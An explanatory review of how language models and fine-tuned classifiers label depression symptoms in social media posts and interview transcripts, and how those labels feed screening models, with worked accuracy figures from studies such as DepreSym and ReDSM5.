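# Labelling depression symptoms in online posts and interviews with language models, and using the labels for screening

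## Depression questionnaires, the two kinds of text, and the two-stage method

In depression research, symptom annotation means marking a text for each symptom on a fixed list, such as low mood, poor sleep or tiredness. The text may be a single social media post or everything one person said in an interview. Researchers now often use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT, for this work. They then feed the labels into a much simpler statistical model, which estimates who is depressed or how severe their depression is.

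In an invented example, someone writes on a forum: "Four nights now of staring at the ceiling. Rang in sick again, couldn't face the shower." A language model with a list of nine symptoms marks sleep trouble and loss of energy as present and the other seven as absent. It labels the person's other 300 posts in the same way. A second model, say a decision-tree classifier, takes the number of posts showing each symptom (22 for sleep trouble, 15 for low mood, and so on) and returns a probability of 0.7 that the person is depressed.

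Another person is asked about sleep in an interview and answers: "I wake at three most nights, and by the afternoon I can't follow what people are saying." Here the language model rates eight symptoms from 0 to 3 using the whole transcript. It gives a 2 for sleep and a 2 for concentration, and the eight ratings add up to 11. The second model, a regression that researchers fitted to earlier interviews, then converts the eight ratings into an estimated questionnaire score. The language model's ratings were too high in those interviews, so the regression gives a lower score of 9. The usual threshold is 10, so this person screens negative, although the language model's total would have given a positive screen.

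In both cases, the two-stage method uses a language model to label symptoms and a downstream model to turn the labels into a screening result. Whether that result is right depends on how depression is defined, and the common instruments define it differently.

### Questionnaires and the diagnosis

The nine symptoms come from the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. They are depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, changes in sleep, visible restlessness or slowness, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. To diagnose major depression, a clinician must find at least five of them in the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause real distress or impairment, and the clinician must rule out other explanations, such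 as a drug, a physical illness or a past manic episode.

The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) is a self-report questionnaire covering the same nine symptoms. Respondents mark how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) through 1 (several days) and 2 (more than half the days) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27, and 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the lowest scores for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. *Cultural adaptation and psychometric properties of the 8-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* describes a version of the shorter PHQ-8 adapted for use in Madagascar, which defined "several days" as two to six of the fourteen days and "nearly every day" as at least twelve.

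The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item, on suicidal thoughts, so its maximum score is 24. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* explains that surveys omitted the item because not all interviewers had mental health training. It also notes that the omission barely changes total scores, since active thoughts of self-harm are uncommon in the general population.

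The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) is longer, with 21 items that also cover the past two weeks. For each item, the respondent chooses from statements of increasing intensity, scored from 0 to 3. The maximum total is 63, and scores are conventionally classed as mild from 14, moderate from 20 and severe from 29. Several items, such as crying, pessimism and loss of interest in sex, have no counterpart in the PHQ, so a model needs additional evidence to fill in a BDI-II.

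A PHQ-8 total of 10 or more is the usual screening threshold, but it is not a diagnosis. Someone who answers "several days" to six items and "more than half the days" to the other two scores 10, but has only two symptoms at the frequency that the PHQ's version of the five-symptom rule requires. Anyone who meets that rule scores at least 10, because five symptoms at "more than half the days" already add up to 10.

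*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Compared with semistructured diagnostic interviews, which are designed for trained clinicians, a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more identified 85% of the people with major depression and falsely flagged 15% of the people without it. Compared with fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers can give, the share of cases found was lower by a median of 21 percentage points across cut-offs. A language model that reproduced every PHQ-9 score would therefore still make these errors about the diagnosis. This matters because most research on predicting depression from interviews uses a PHQ total as its criterion, the outside measure for checking predictions. Clinicians' ratings, such as those on the Montgomery-Asberg scale (MADRS),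 are less common.

### Posts and interview transcripts

People's social media posts are mostly about something other than their health. A user with several hundred posts may mention sleep or mood in only a handful, so much of the work is finding those posts. These users usually haven't filled in a depression questionnaire, so researchers infer who is depressed from what users disclose, such as "I was diagnosed with depression last year", or from regular posting in a support forum. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Aleagha, Zohari and Chehreghani, 2025) discusses three Reddit collections, RSDD, eRisk2018 and TRT, whose makers used such methods.

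Self-disclosure makes it easy to collect large samples, but it is an imprecise criterion for depression. The diagnosis may have been made years before or after the post that a model labels, whereas the questionnaires and the DSM-5 rule all cover a single two-week period. The comparison group will also contain depressed people who never mentioned their depression. A classifier can then score well by recognising people who talk about depression rather than people who have it.

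Interview transcripts are few, but each comes with a questionnaire score. Most of the English-language work uses two overlapping collections from the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT) at the University of Southern California. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, 2014) describes the parent collection, which covers anxiety and post-traumatic stress as well as depression, and includes both distressed and non-distressed people.

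| | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 189 | 275 (the same 189 and 86 more) |
| Control of the virtual interviewer | a person in another room | a person for 189, software for 86 |
| Transcripts | by hand | automatic speech recognition |
| Training / development / test | 107 / 35 / 47 | 163 / 56 / 56 |
| PHQ-8 total of 10 or more | 57 (30%) | 86 (31%) |

The interviewer in both is Ellie, an animated character. In DAIC-WOZ a hidden operator controlled what Ellie said, which is why the name includes "Wizard of Oz". *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) reports that the operator chose from 191 fixed prompts, ranging from questions about lifestyle and sleep to expressions of sympathy and requests to say more. The sessions lasted 7 to 33 minutes and averaged 16, according to USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database*. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the participants in the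 larger collection as US adults from the general and veteran populations. They completed the PHQ-8 before the interview, so nothing Ellie said could have affected their scores.

E-DAIC comes from the 2019 Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, filled its test part entirely with interviews that software had run without an operator, to test whether predictions would remain accurate without one. The training and development parts contain only 30 such interviews, against 189 with an operator. A system's published score therefore comes from interviews without an operator, although it was trained mostly on interviews with one.

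These collections have practical limits. The E-DAIC test part holds 21 people with a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more, so each one found or missed changes the measured detection rate by almost five percentage points. Scores for single symptoms are scarcer than totals. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had totals for all 189 DAIC-WOZ participants but item scores for only the 142 in the training and development parts. Lin also found that the depressed/not-depressed flag supplied with the data contradicts the threshold of 10 for six of the 275 people. ICT releases the data only to academic and other non-profit researchers. To comply with the licences, Lin ran every model on a local workstation, which ruled out commercial models accessed over the internet.

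### Labels as training targets and labels as inputs

Researchers use symptom labels in two different ways. Tang and colleagues' system, SIGMA, uses them as training targets. It takes the text, sound and video of an E-DAIC interview, predicts the participant's answer to each of the eight PHQ-8 items, and adds up the predictions. The labels are the participants' own answers, and the system needs them only during training.

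Tang and colleagues compare their system with a 2024 one by Sadeghi and colleagues, which uses the labels as inputs. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, extracted indicators of depression from the transcripts, and a second model combined these with measurements of facial behaviour to predict the total score. Some systems use labels both to train a model and as inputs. Aleagha and colleagues describe one for Reddit in which regular expressions, sentiment models and rules of thumb first produced weak labels, which no human checked one by one. The developers used these to train a detector for the PHQ-9 symptoms, then fed the detector's output into a model that predicts depression.

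Labelling errors have different effects depending on whether the labels are used to train a detector or as inputs to a second model. If a labeller marks fatigue wherever the word "tired" occurs, including in "tired of this government", a detector trained on those labels will tend to repeat the mistake, whereas random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples. When labels are inputs, a constant error does little harm. If a language model rates everyone's sleep one point too high, a regression fitted to those ratings will correct for it. The regression cannot correct an error that varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to depression, such as higher ratings for talkative people. Using labels as inputs also means that the language model must process every new person, and a later version of it may rate differently from the one whose ratings the second model learned from.

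### Measures of accuracy, and a base-rate example

Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that a model flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model does not flag.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

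Raw agreement overstates how well raters agree on rare symptoms, because they would agree on most posts by chance. If two raters each marked suicidal thoughts in 10% of posts at random, they would agree on 82% of all posts (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance. It depends only on how the cases are ranked, not on the threshold. SIGMA had an AUC of 0.89 on the E-DAIC test set, but at the threshold of 10 its sensitivity was 0.59, and its average predictions missed 10 of the 21 people who screened positive on the questionnaire. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across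 all levels of recall. Its chance level equals the share of positive cases, so an AUPRC of 0.4 is poor when 30% of cases are positive but good when 5% are.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and actual questionnaire scores, in points. SIGMA's MAE was 3.30 on the 24-point PHQ-8 and 3.36 from the transcript alone, which suggests that sound and video added very little. MAE does not show whether predictions are too high or too low. SIGMA overestimated people with scores of 0 to 4 by 2.4 points on average and underestimated those with scores of 10 to 19 by about as much, so it missed many positive screens despite a respectable average error.

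Precision, the share of flagged people who are depressed, depends on how common depression is among the people screened as well as on the model. If 5% of 1,000 people are depressed, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 40 of the 50 depressed people and 190 of the other 950, so its precision is 17%. If 30% are depressed, the same tool flags 240 of the 300 depressed people and 140 of the other 700, and its precision is 63%. It misses 10 depressed people in the first group and 60 in the second.

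In DAIC-WOZ, 30% of participants reach the PHQ-8 threshold of 10. *PHQ-8 Days* reports that 4.2% of adults in a 2006 US survey of 198,678 people met the criterion for major depression. The survey figure uses a stricter five-symptom rule, and a threshold of 10 would count more of the public as positive, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, precision or AUPRC measured on DAIC-WOZ will overstate what the same tool would achieve in the general population.

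## Fine-tuned symptom classifiers as a layer in depression detection

Researchers first added a symptom step between the posts and the prediction because models that went straight from text to diagnosis generalised poorly. Such a model could separate self-declared depressed users from other users in one collection and then fail on another, even when both came from Reddit. *Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early symptom step from 2015, in which Karmen and colleagues matched forum posts against a hand-compiled symptom lexicon and combined the matches into a depression score. In 2022, several groups moved from word lists to trained classifiers. By 2026, according to *SynSym* (2026), predicted symptoms were a common input to models that classify disorders.

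### Nine symptoms from hand-written patterns

For *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022), Nguyen, Yates and colleagues had no symptom-labelled posts to train on, so they made weak labels by writing search patterns for each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. One pattern matches "can't sleep" with or without the apostrophe. They ran the patterns over posts from 127 mental-health forums on Reddit and over a second collection that excludes such forums, and used the matches as positive examples.

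Pattern matching produces many false positives, so Nguyen and colleagues used four filters to remove the most common kinds. The filters targeted negations ("I never feel worthless now", to use invented examples), posts about someone else ("my sister can't sleep"), conditionals ("if I can't sleep, I read"), and happy posts ("can't sleep, so excited for tomorrow!"). When they put the removed posts back into the training data, the symptom classifiers' average F1 fell by nearly 0.12. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.) Happy posts lowered F1 the most, by about 0.04, and third-person posts lowered it by about 0.03. The researchers wanted negative examples that closely resembled positive ones, such as posts that mention sleep without matching a pattern, or positive examples with "I" changed to "she".

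They then trained nine small classifiers, one per symptom, on top of BERT, a Google language model that turns text into lists of numbers. F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating on 900 posts that three people had labelled. Some errors came from phrases that sounded like symptoms but referred to something narrow, such as being unable to concentrate on a particular film.

The second stage processes a user's posts in chronological order. In the most compact version, each post is represented by nine numbers, one score per symptom, and a small network detects combinations across neighbouring posts. Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding up scores over two-week windows, as the PHQ-9 does, but most windows held too few posts and the results were worse. They froze the symptom classifiers while training the second stage on the depressed/not-depressed labels, because otherwise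 the "fatigue" score could have come to measure anything that happened to separate the two groups.

The three Reddit collections differ in how their makers chose users. RSDD has about 9,000 users who reported a diagnosis and 107,000 matched controls, and excludes posts from mental-health forums. eRisk2018 has 214 such users and 1,493 controls, and includes those posts. TRT takes its 6,805 depressed users from the r/depression forum and its 57,155 controls from r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. The table gives the F1 for depressed users. The "vectors" version passes on each symptom classifier's internal numbers instead of its final score, and "scores + 1" adds a tenth number per post whose meaning is learned in training.

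| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, no symptom step | Nine scores | Vectors | Scores + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
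| eRisk | RSDD | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The symptom step lowers accuracy within a collection. It helps when a model is trained on one collection and tested on another, but very unevenly. For the two transfers out of TRT, the nine symptom scores average an F1 of 0.38, against 0.19 for BERT. For the other four transfers, the nine scores average 0.46 and BERT 0.44, while vectors reach 0.48. The large gain therefore depends on one training set with an odd control group. Part of that gain also comes from where the cut-off falls. On eRisk, the BERT model trained on TRT ranked users about as well as the nine scores did (AUC 0.84 against 0.85), but its F1 was only 0.15.

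### Why a narrower input can transfer better

The depressed and control groups in a training set differ in depression and also in how researchers collected them. Training rewards a model for using any difference that separates the groups. In TRT, for example, the controls write like people on r/AskReddit. BERT represents each post with hundreds of numbers that record topic and style as well as mood, so a model on top of it can learn to recognize AskReddit users. That doesn't help on RSDD, whose controls come from elsewhere. Nine symptom scores carry little information about style or topic, so the second-stage model has to rely mostly on symptoms.

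Adding the tenth number tests this explanation directly. It raised F1 within every collection but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.21, about the same as BERT, in the transfer from TRT to RSDD. One unconstrained number per post was enough for the model to use the shortcut again. The eRisk result fits the explanation less well, since F1 there stayed at 0.40.

All three collections define depression by disclosure or forum membership, and limiting a model's input to symptoms can't remove the resulting bias. A symptom counter still favours people who talk about their symptoms, so these transfer results are weak evidence of agreement with a questionnaire or a clinician.

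Nguyen and colleagues also compared their models with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, giving it eight examples and testing on 200 users per collection. GPT-3 scored between 0.49 and 0.61, against 0.62 to 0.85 for the symptom models. The comparison favoured the symptom models, which had hundreds of posts per user, while GPT-3's input limit left room for only a few, chosen at random.

### Thirty-eight symptoms across seven disorders

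Zhang and colleagues had people label the sentences in their dataset, PsySym, which covers 38 symptoms of seven disorders, including depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and ADHD. They took most of the symptoms from the DSM-5 and merged differently worded versions of the same symptom. Depressed mood is a symptom of five of the seven disorders, which is one reason to model them together.

To find sentences worth labelling, Zhang and colleagues computed how close each Reddit sentence was to a description of each symptom and kept the closest. Thirty-one paid volunteers, some of them psychiatrists, then labelled 8,554 sentences, with three people labelling each one. Agreement on whether a sentence concerned a symptom was high, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.77. The selection favoured typical phrasing, so ordinary posts would probably be harder to label. Agreement on whether the writer actually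 had the symptom, as opposed to denying it or wondering about it, was only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict the share of annotators who had marked a case as uncertain.

They also added 83,779 control sentences from people who had never posted in a mental-health forum, because most of what people write has nothing to do with symptoms. On a test set that included control sentences, a classifier trained with them had an average F1 of 0.67, and one trained without them had 0.31.

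To detect disorders, Zhang and colleagues represented each post as a vector of 38 symptom probabilities and combined a user's vectors into a prediction with the same kind of network that Nguyen and colleagues used. The data held 5,624 users with a self-reported diagnosis and 20,981 controls. Average F1 over nine disorders was 0.44 for a model based on word frequencies, 0.51 for BERT with 768 numbers per post, and 0.55 for the 38 probabilities. Giving less weight to posts about other people and to symptoms that the writer probably didn't have raised the last score to 0.57.

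Here the narrow input gave better results within a single collection, which it had not done for Nguyen and colleagues. The make-up of the data may have helped. Zhang and colleagues deleted the posts that disclosed a diagnosis but kept other mental-health posts, and none of the controls had ever used a mental-health forum. A detector trained on sentences from those forums can easily tell such groups apart. The averages also cover nine disorders, so they don't show how much of the gain applies to depression.

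### Enlarging a clinician-labelled set by self-training

Self-training can extend a small set of clinicians' labels, which are slow to produce. A model learns from the labelled set, labels a larger unlabelled one, and then trains again on both. Farruque, Goebel and colleagues applied this to tweets in *Depression symptoms modelling from social media text* (2024, first released as a preprint in 2022).

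Farruque and colleagues began with 42,691 tweets by people who had disclosed depression, and used existing models to narrow these to 6,077 that looked depressive. Four annotators, including a practising clinician and a holder of a psychiatry PhD, labelled 1,500 of them. The majority label counted, or the clinician's where there was no majority. Although all 1,500 tweets had passed the filter, the annotators found no evidence of depression in 785, and only 539 showed a specific symptom. Of these 539, the researchers used 377 for training and 162 for testing. Agreement between annotators was modest, with an overall Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) of 0.31.

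The first symptom model and a zero-shot model then labelled further tweets from the pool. The zero-shot model needs no training examples and picks the symptom whose description is closest to the tweet. Macro-F1 in the table is the unweighted average over ten symptoms (agitation and slowness count separately), while weighted F1 gives common symptoms more influence.

| Added to the 377 annotated tweets | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | Suicidal thoughts: precision / recall |
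|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.45 |
| 2,491 tweets with the first model's labels | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.55 |
| 2,248 tweets with the zero-shot model's labels | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.64 |
| 2,491 tweets with both models' labels | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| the same, and 1,699 tweets from other labelled sources | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
| the same, and about 22,000 loosely related tweets | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.82 |

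The model gained almost nothing from its own labels alone, since they mostly repeat what it already does. Combining two models that make different mistakes worked better. The largest apparent gain, from 0.35 to 0.45, comes from two rare symptoms. Weight change went from 0 to 0.86 and fatigue from 0 to 0.29, which amounts to three tweets about weight and one about fatigue in the test set. Several common symptoms got slightly worse in the same round. Loss of interest, indecisiveness and slowness started with an F1 of zero and stayed there, because a model that never predicts a symptom can't collect new examples of it.

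Errors can build up in this process because no person checked the labels between rounds, which Farruque and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to cost. The falling precision for suicidal thoughts is consistent with such a build-up. Precision for worthlessness also fell, from 0.49 to 0.35, so by the end about two in three of those labels were wrong. Recall rose for both symptoms, and someone screening for suicide risk might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. But when the labels are used to train another round, the wrong ones teach the next model to make the same mistakes. The most frequent word pairs in the final set's worthlessness tweets include "hate ibs" and "ibs hate", presumably from a few people complaining about irritable bowel syndrome. The test set contained only tweets with at least one symptom, so the precision figures leave out false alarms on tweets with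 no symptoms.

Later work has tried other ways to deal with scarce labels. *SynSym* proposes synthetic training sentences. Bao and Otero (2026), in *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, found that language models struggled to apply a consistent standard of evidence for most of the 21 BDI-II symptoms, whether they were given instructions, given examples or fine-tuned. They instead condensed labelled examples into a short written guideline for each symptom, and the guidelines also generalized to data on bipolar and eating disorders.

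### From Reddit sentences to tweets

*ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) is a more careful source of labels. It contains 1,484 full Reddit posts rebuilt from DepreSym, an earlier set of sentences with expert labels for the BDI-II symptoms. A licensed psychologist read every post, marked the sentences that supported or contradicted each of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, and wrote a short reason for each decision. The psychologist found no symptom in 392 posts. Depressed mood appears 328 times and psychomotor change only 35. The best baseline, a small fine-tuned language model, reached a macro-F1 of 0.49.

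In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptoms*, Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026) tested whether Twitter users who report ADHD and those who report autism describe different depressive symptoms. They used 1.28 million tweets from 622 users in the ADHD group and 170 in the autism group. A general-purpose model first filtered the tweets for depressive content. A classifier trained on ReDSM5, which reached 0.90, then scored each remaining tweet for nine symptoms.

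The 0.90 was measured on an easier task than classifying the tweets. Rizwan and colleagues had dropped the 427 annotations marked as symptom-free, so every sentence in training and testing had at least one symptom, and the classifier only had to decide which. Its training never rewarded low scores on all nine symptoms, so it tends to find a symptom in any text. A reply remarking that it was not yet 11am scored 0.99 for sleep problems, and a tweet wishing everyone a lovely day scored 0.998 for depressed mood.

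The filter was meant to keep such tweets out, but at the usual setting it passed 37% of all tweets, and the classifier found a symptom in 78% of those. When Rizwan and colleagues checked two samples by hand, precision was 0.13 and 0.09, so roughly nine in ten labelled tweets had no symptom. Tests on PsySym's control sentences had shown the same weakness four years earlier.

The change of platform separately lowered the classifier's performance, but by much less. On the 50 checked tweets that did contain a symptom, its F1, pooled over symptoms, was about 0.7, compared with 0.90 on Reddit sentences. With only 50 tweets, this is a rough estimate.

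The revised study used a second language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether each tweet described its writer's own experience. It also raised each symptom's threshold nine-tenths of the way to 1, for example from 0.43 to 0.94 for fatigue. These changes left 4.8% of the tweets and raised precision to between 0.48 and 0.59. The reference labels are uncertain, however. One of the study's authors labelled 150 tweets and found symptoms in 74, while Claude Opus 5.5 found them in 38 (kappa 0.28), and the same author settled the disagreements.

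Better labels changed the findings. The first version reported six robust differences: more language about concentration, sleep, appetite and fatigue among ADHD users, and more about suicidal thoughts and loss of interest among autistic users. All six held at five settings of the filter, but every setting used the same faulty classifier, so the check could not detect its errors. After the revision, only the differences in concentration and suicidal thoughts remained stable. The difference in loss of interest disappeared. The difference in suicidal thoughts roughly doubled but is still small, with a randomly chosen autistic user scoring higher than a randomly chosen ADHD user about 61% of the time.

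Because precision was lower for autistic users, Rizwan and colleagues also tested how much labelling error could differ between groups before the results changed. Lowering the ADHD group's sleep scores by 4% was enough to erase the sleep difference, whereas the two stable differences remained after reductions of up to about 14%. Even with more accurate labels, the concentration result would be hard to interpret, because poor concentration is a core feature of ADHD and the classifier gives the same label to someone describing their ADHD as to someone describing depression.

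## GPT-4 and human assessors labelling the same Reddit sentences

In 2023 researchers began to test whether a general-purpose language model, given only written instructions, could take over the slow work of labelling sentences. *DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023) compared three human assessors with two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 21,580 Reddit sentences. The journal version (Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2025) added Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. All three models are now several generations old, but their full counts are public, so readers can work out what kinds of error they made. Later researchers have tried newer models on the same sentences.

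### A pool of sentences and a strict test of relevance

The sentences come from the 2023 round of eRisk, a yearly competition on detecting health risks in online text. The organisers split the posts of 3,107 Reddit users into 3.8 million sentences and asked teams to find the ones relevant to each of the 21 BDI-II symptoms. Ten teams entered 37 search systems, and each system ranked up to 1,000 sentences per symptom. The collection was too large to read in full for every symptom, so the researchers took the top 50 sentences from each ranking and merged the duplicates. This left between 829 and 1,150 sentences per symptom, out of a possible 1,850. Assessors never saw sentences that no system ranked in its top 50, so DepreSym can't show how much evidence the searches missed.

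Assessors marked a sentence as relevant only if it was on topic and gave explicit information about the writer's own state. For loss of energy, a remark that low electrolytes can leave a person short of energy fails the second condition, while a writer's statement that even brushing their teeth is exhausting meets both. The second condition was the difficult part, because a search system had ranked the pooled sentences highly and most were on topic in some way. A sentence can meet both conditions without reporting a symptom, so "I sleep fine these days" could count as relevant to sleep. Anyone using these labels as symptom counts in a downstream model would first have to separate out such denials.

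The assessors were a psychologist and two computer scientists, one a doctoral student and the other a postdoc. They first labelled sentences for three symptoms, with the option to answer "undecided", and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32. After a briefing to settle ambiguities, they relabelled the same three symptoms without the "undecided" option, and alpha rose to 0.51. Over all 21 symptoms it was 0.60, below the 0.667 that methodologists usually ask for. The briefing probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because in the second round the assessors were rereading sentences they had already judged and could no longer answer "undecided", and the 0.60 includes 18 symptoms that the earlier figures leave out.

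Because agreement stayed moderate, the researchers produced two sets of reference labels. The consensus set counts a sentence as relevant only if all three assessors marked it, which gives 2,471 sentences (11%). The majority set requires at least two of the three and has 4,531 (21%). Almost half of the sentences in the majority set were therefore marked by only two assessors.

### Three language models against the same labels

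The models received the same guidelines and example sentences as the assessors. GPT-4's labels compare with the consensus set as follows:

| | Consensus: relevant | Consensus: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: relevant | 2,296 | 4,755 | 7,051 |
| GPT-4: not relevant | 175 | 14,354 | 14,529 |
| Total | 2,471 | 19,109 | 21,580 |

Precision is 2,296 / 7,051, or 0.33, and recall is 2,296 / 2,471, or 0.93. Kappa takes three steps:

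- Observed agreement: (2,296 + 14,354) / 21,580 = 0.7716.
- Chance agreement: GPT-4 called 32.67% of the sentences relevant and the consensus 11.45%. Two independent raters with these rates would both say "relevant" in 0.3267 × 0.1145 = 0.0374 of cases and both say "not relevant" in 0.6733 × 0.8855 = 0.5962, which adds up to 0.6336.
- κ = (0.7716 − 0.6336) / (1 − 0.6336) = 0.38.

Agreement was 77%, but a rater who called every sentence "not relevant" would have agreed with the consensus 88.5% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

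GPT-4's "not relevant" labels are much more reliable than its "relevant" ones. It mislabelled 175 of the 14,529 sentences it rejected (1.2%) and 4,755 of the 7,051 it flagged (67%). This is partly because most of the sentences in the pool are irrelevant, so a rejection is usually right whoever makes it. GPT-4 also tended to flag doubtful sentences. It flagged a quarter of the irrelevant ones, which outnumber the relevant ones by nearly eight to one and so make up most of the sentences it flagged.

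ChatGPT flagged more than half of the pool, and so did Vicuna:

| Model | Flagged | Precision / recall, consensus | Kappa, consensus | Precision / recall, majority | Kappa, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 11,635 | 0.20 / 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.94 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 7,051 | 0.33 / 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Vicuna | 12,552 | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.12 | unclear | 0.22 |

Vicuna's results against the majority labels are unclear because the published counts probably contain an error. Its counts of relevant sentences found and missed are identical to GPT-4's (3,916 and 615), and the published counts imply 57% agreement, whereas the article's text gives 71%.

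The consensus rule makes the models look worse than comparing them with any one assessor does. About a third of GPT-4's false alarms under that rule (1,620 of 4,755) were sentences that two of the three assessors had accepted. When Pérez and colleagues compared GPT-4 with each assessor separately, it agreed with them slightly less (kappa 0.52 to 0.54) than they agreed with one another (0.58 to 0.65). It did worst on sleep, agreeing with the consensus on 62% of sentences, but the assessors also disagreed more about sleep than about most symptoms.

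The errors mattered less for eRisk's own purpose, which was ranking search systems. The order of the 37 systems under GPT-4's labels had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the official order (1 would mean an identical order). Single assessors' labels reached 0.94 to 0.98, but they had an advantage because they were used to produce the official order.

### People check only what the model flags

Pérez and colleagues propose having GPT-4 discard the sentences it labels irrelevant, so that people label only the rest. They estimated the effect from the labels they already had, without testing the arrangement. People would read 7,051 sentences instead of 21,580, about two-thirds fewer. Labelling the whole pool took each assessor 70 hours on average, so the saving would be about 47 hours per person, though Pérez and colleagues put it at 49.

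Filtering with GPT-4 would also discard 175 consensus sentences (7%) and 615 majority sentences (14%) before anyone read them. These losses would be systematic. If GPT-4 fails to recognise a certain way of describing guilt, for example, that phrasing will be missing from the dataset, and classifiers trained on it won't learn it. ChatGPT, a more lenient filter, would have discarded only 113 consensus sentences but left people more to read, at 11,635 sentences.

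The saving also depends on the pool, where the search systems had already raised the share of relevant sentences to 11%. If only 1% were relevant and GPT-4's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 4 in 100 of the sentences it flagged would be relevant. Ordinary sentences are probably easier to reject than ones a search system picked for resembling a symptom, but DepreSym has no ordinary sentences to test this.

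This arrangement works only if the model's errors are mostly false alarms, which people will catch when they review the sentences it keeps. Nobody reads the sentences it discards, so if it misses many true cases, no one will notice.

### Newer models and written guidelines

Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, found the same tendency to label sentences "relevant" in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and called it "cautious bias". They suggest that small models err towards false alarms rather than missed signs of distress. They tried to correct the bias without retraining the model. For each symptom, they recorded the model's internal activations on sentences paired with right and with wrong answers, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations in a middle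 layer when the model labelled new sentences.

On the 40% of DepreSym held out for testing, correct "not relevant" answers rose from 4,345 to 5,136, and correct "relevant" answers fell from 849 to 830. Precision, estimated from the size of the test set, rose from about 0.20 to about 0.25, still below GPT-4's. Applying the method more strongly cut correct "relevant" answers to 322, so the method has to be tuned on labelled data for each symptom.

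Symptom Induction, a method by Bao and Otero, condenses labelled examples into short guidelines that serve as a model's instructions. They tested it on BDI-Sen, a 2023 collection of Reddit sentences in which three assessors had marked evidence for the BDI-II symptoms. For each symptom, Google's Gemma 3 27B is given up to 15 positive examples and as many negative ones, some about other symptoms and some unrelated. It then writes a guideline that always contains a core question, phrasings that count as evidence, phrasings that don't, typical vocabulary and borderline cases. Smaller models with 3 to 14 billion parameters use the guidelines to label new sentences. Clinicians can read and edit the guidelines.

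Six of the eight smaller models did best with the guidelines. The table shows results for the strongest, Gemma 3 4B, on 624 test sentences.

| How Gemma 3 4B learned the task | Weighted F1 | F1 for loss of pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| symptom definition only | 0.267 | 0.154 |
| up to 30 labelled examples in the prompt | 0.171 | 0.224 |
| fine-tuning | 0.242 | 0.120 |
| written guideline | 0.389 | 0.508 |

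Examples in the prompt made the model flag far too many sentences, with 1,708 false alarms for about 100 correct labels. The guidelines reduced the over-flagging but didn't help with every symptom. F1 for loss of energy stayed at zero, because words like "tired" and "drained" fit the separate BDI-II item on fatigue equally well.

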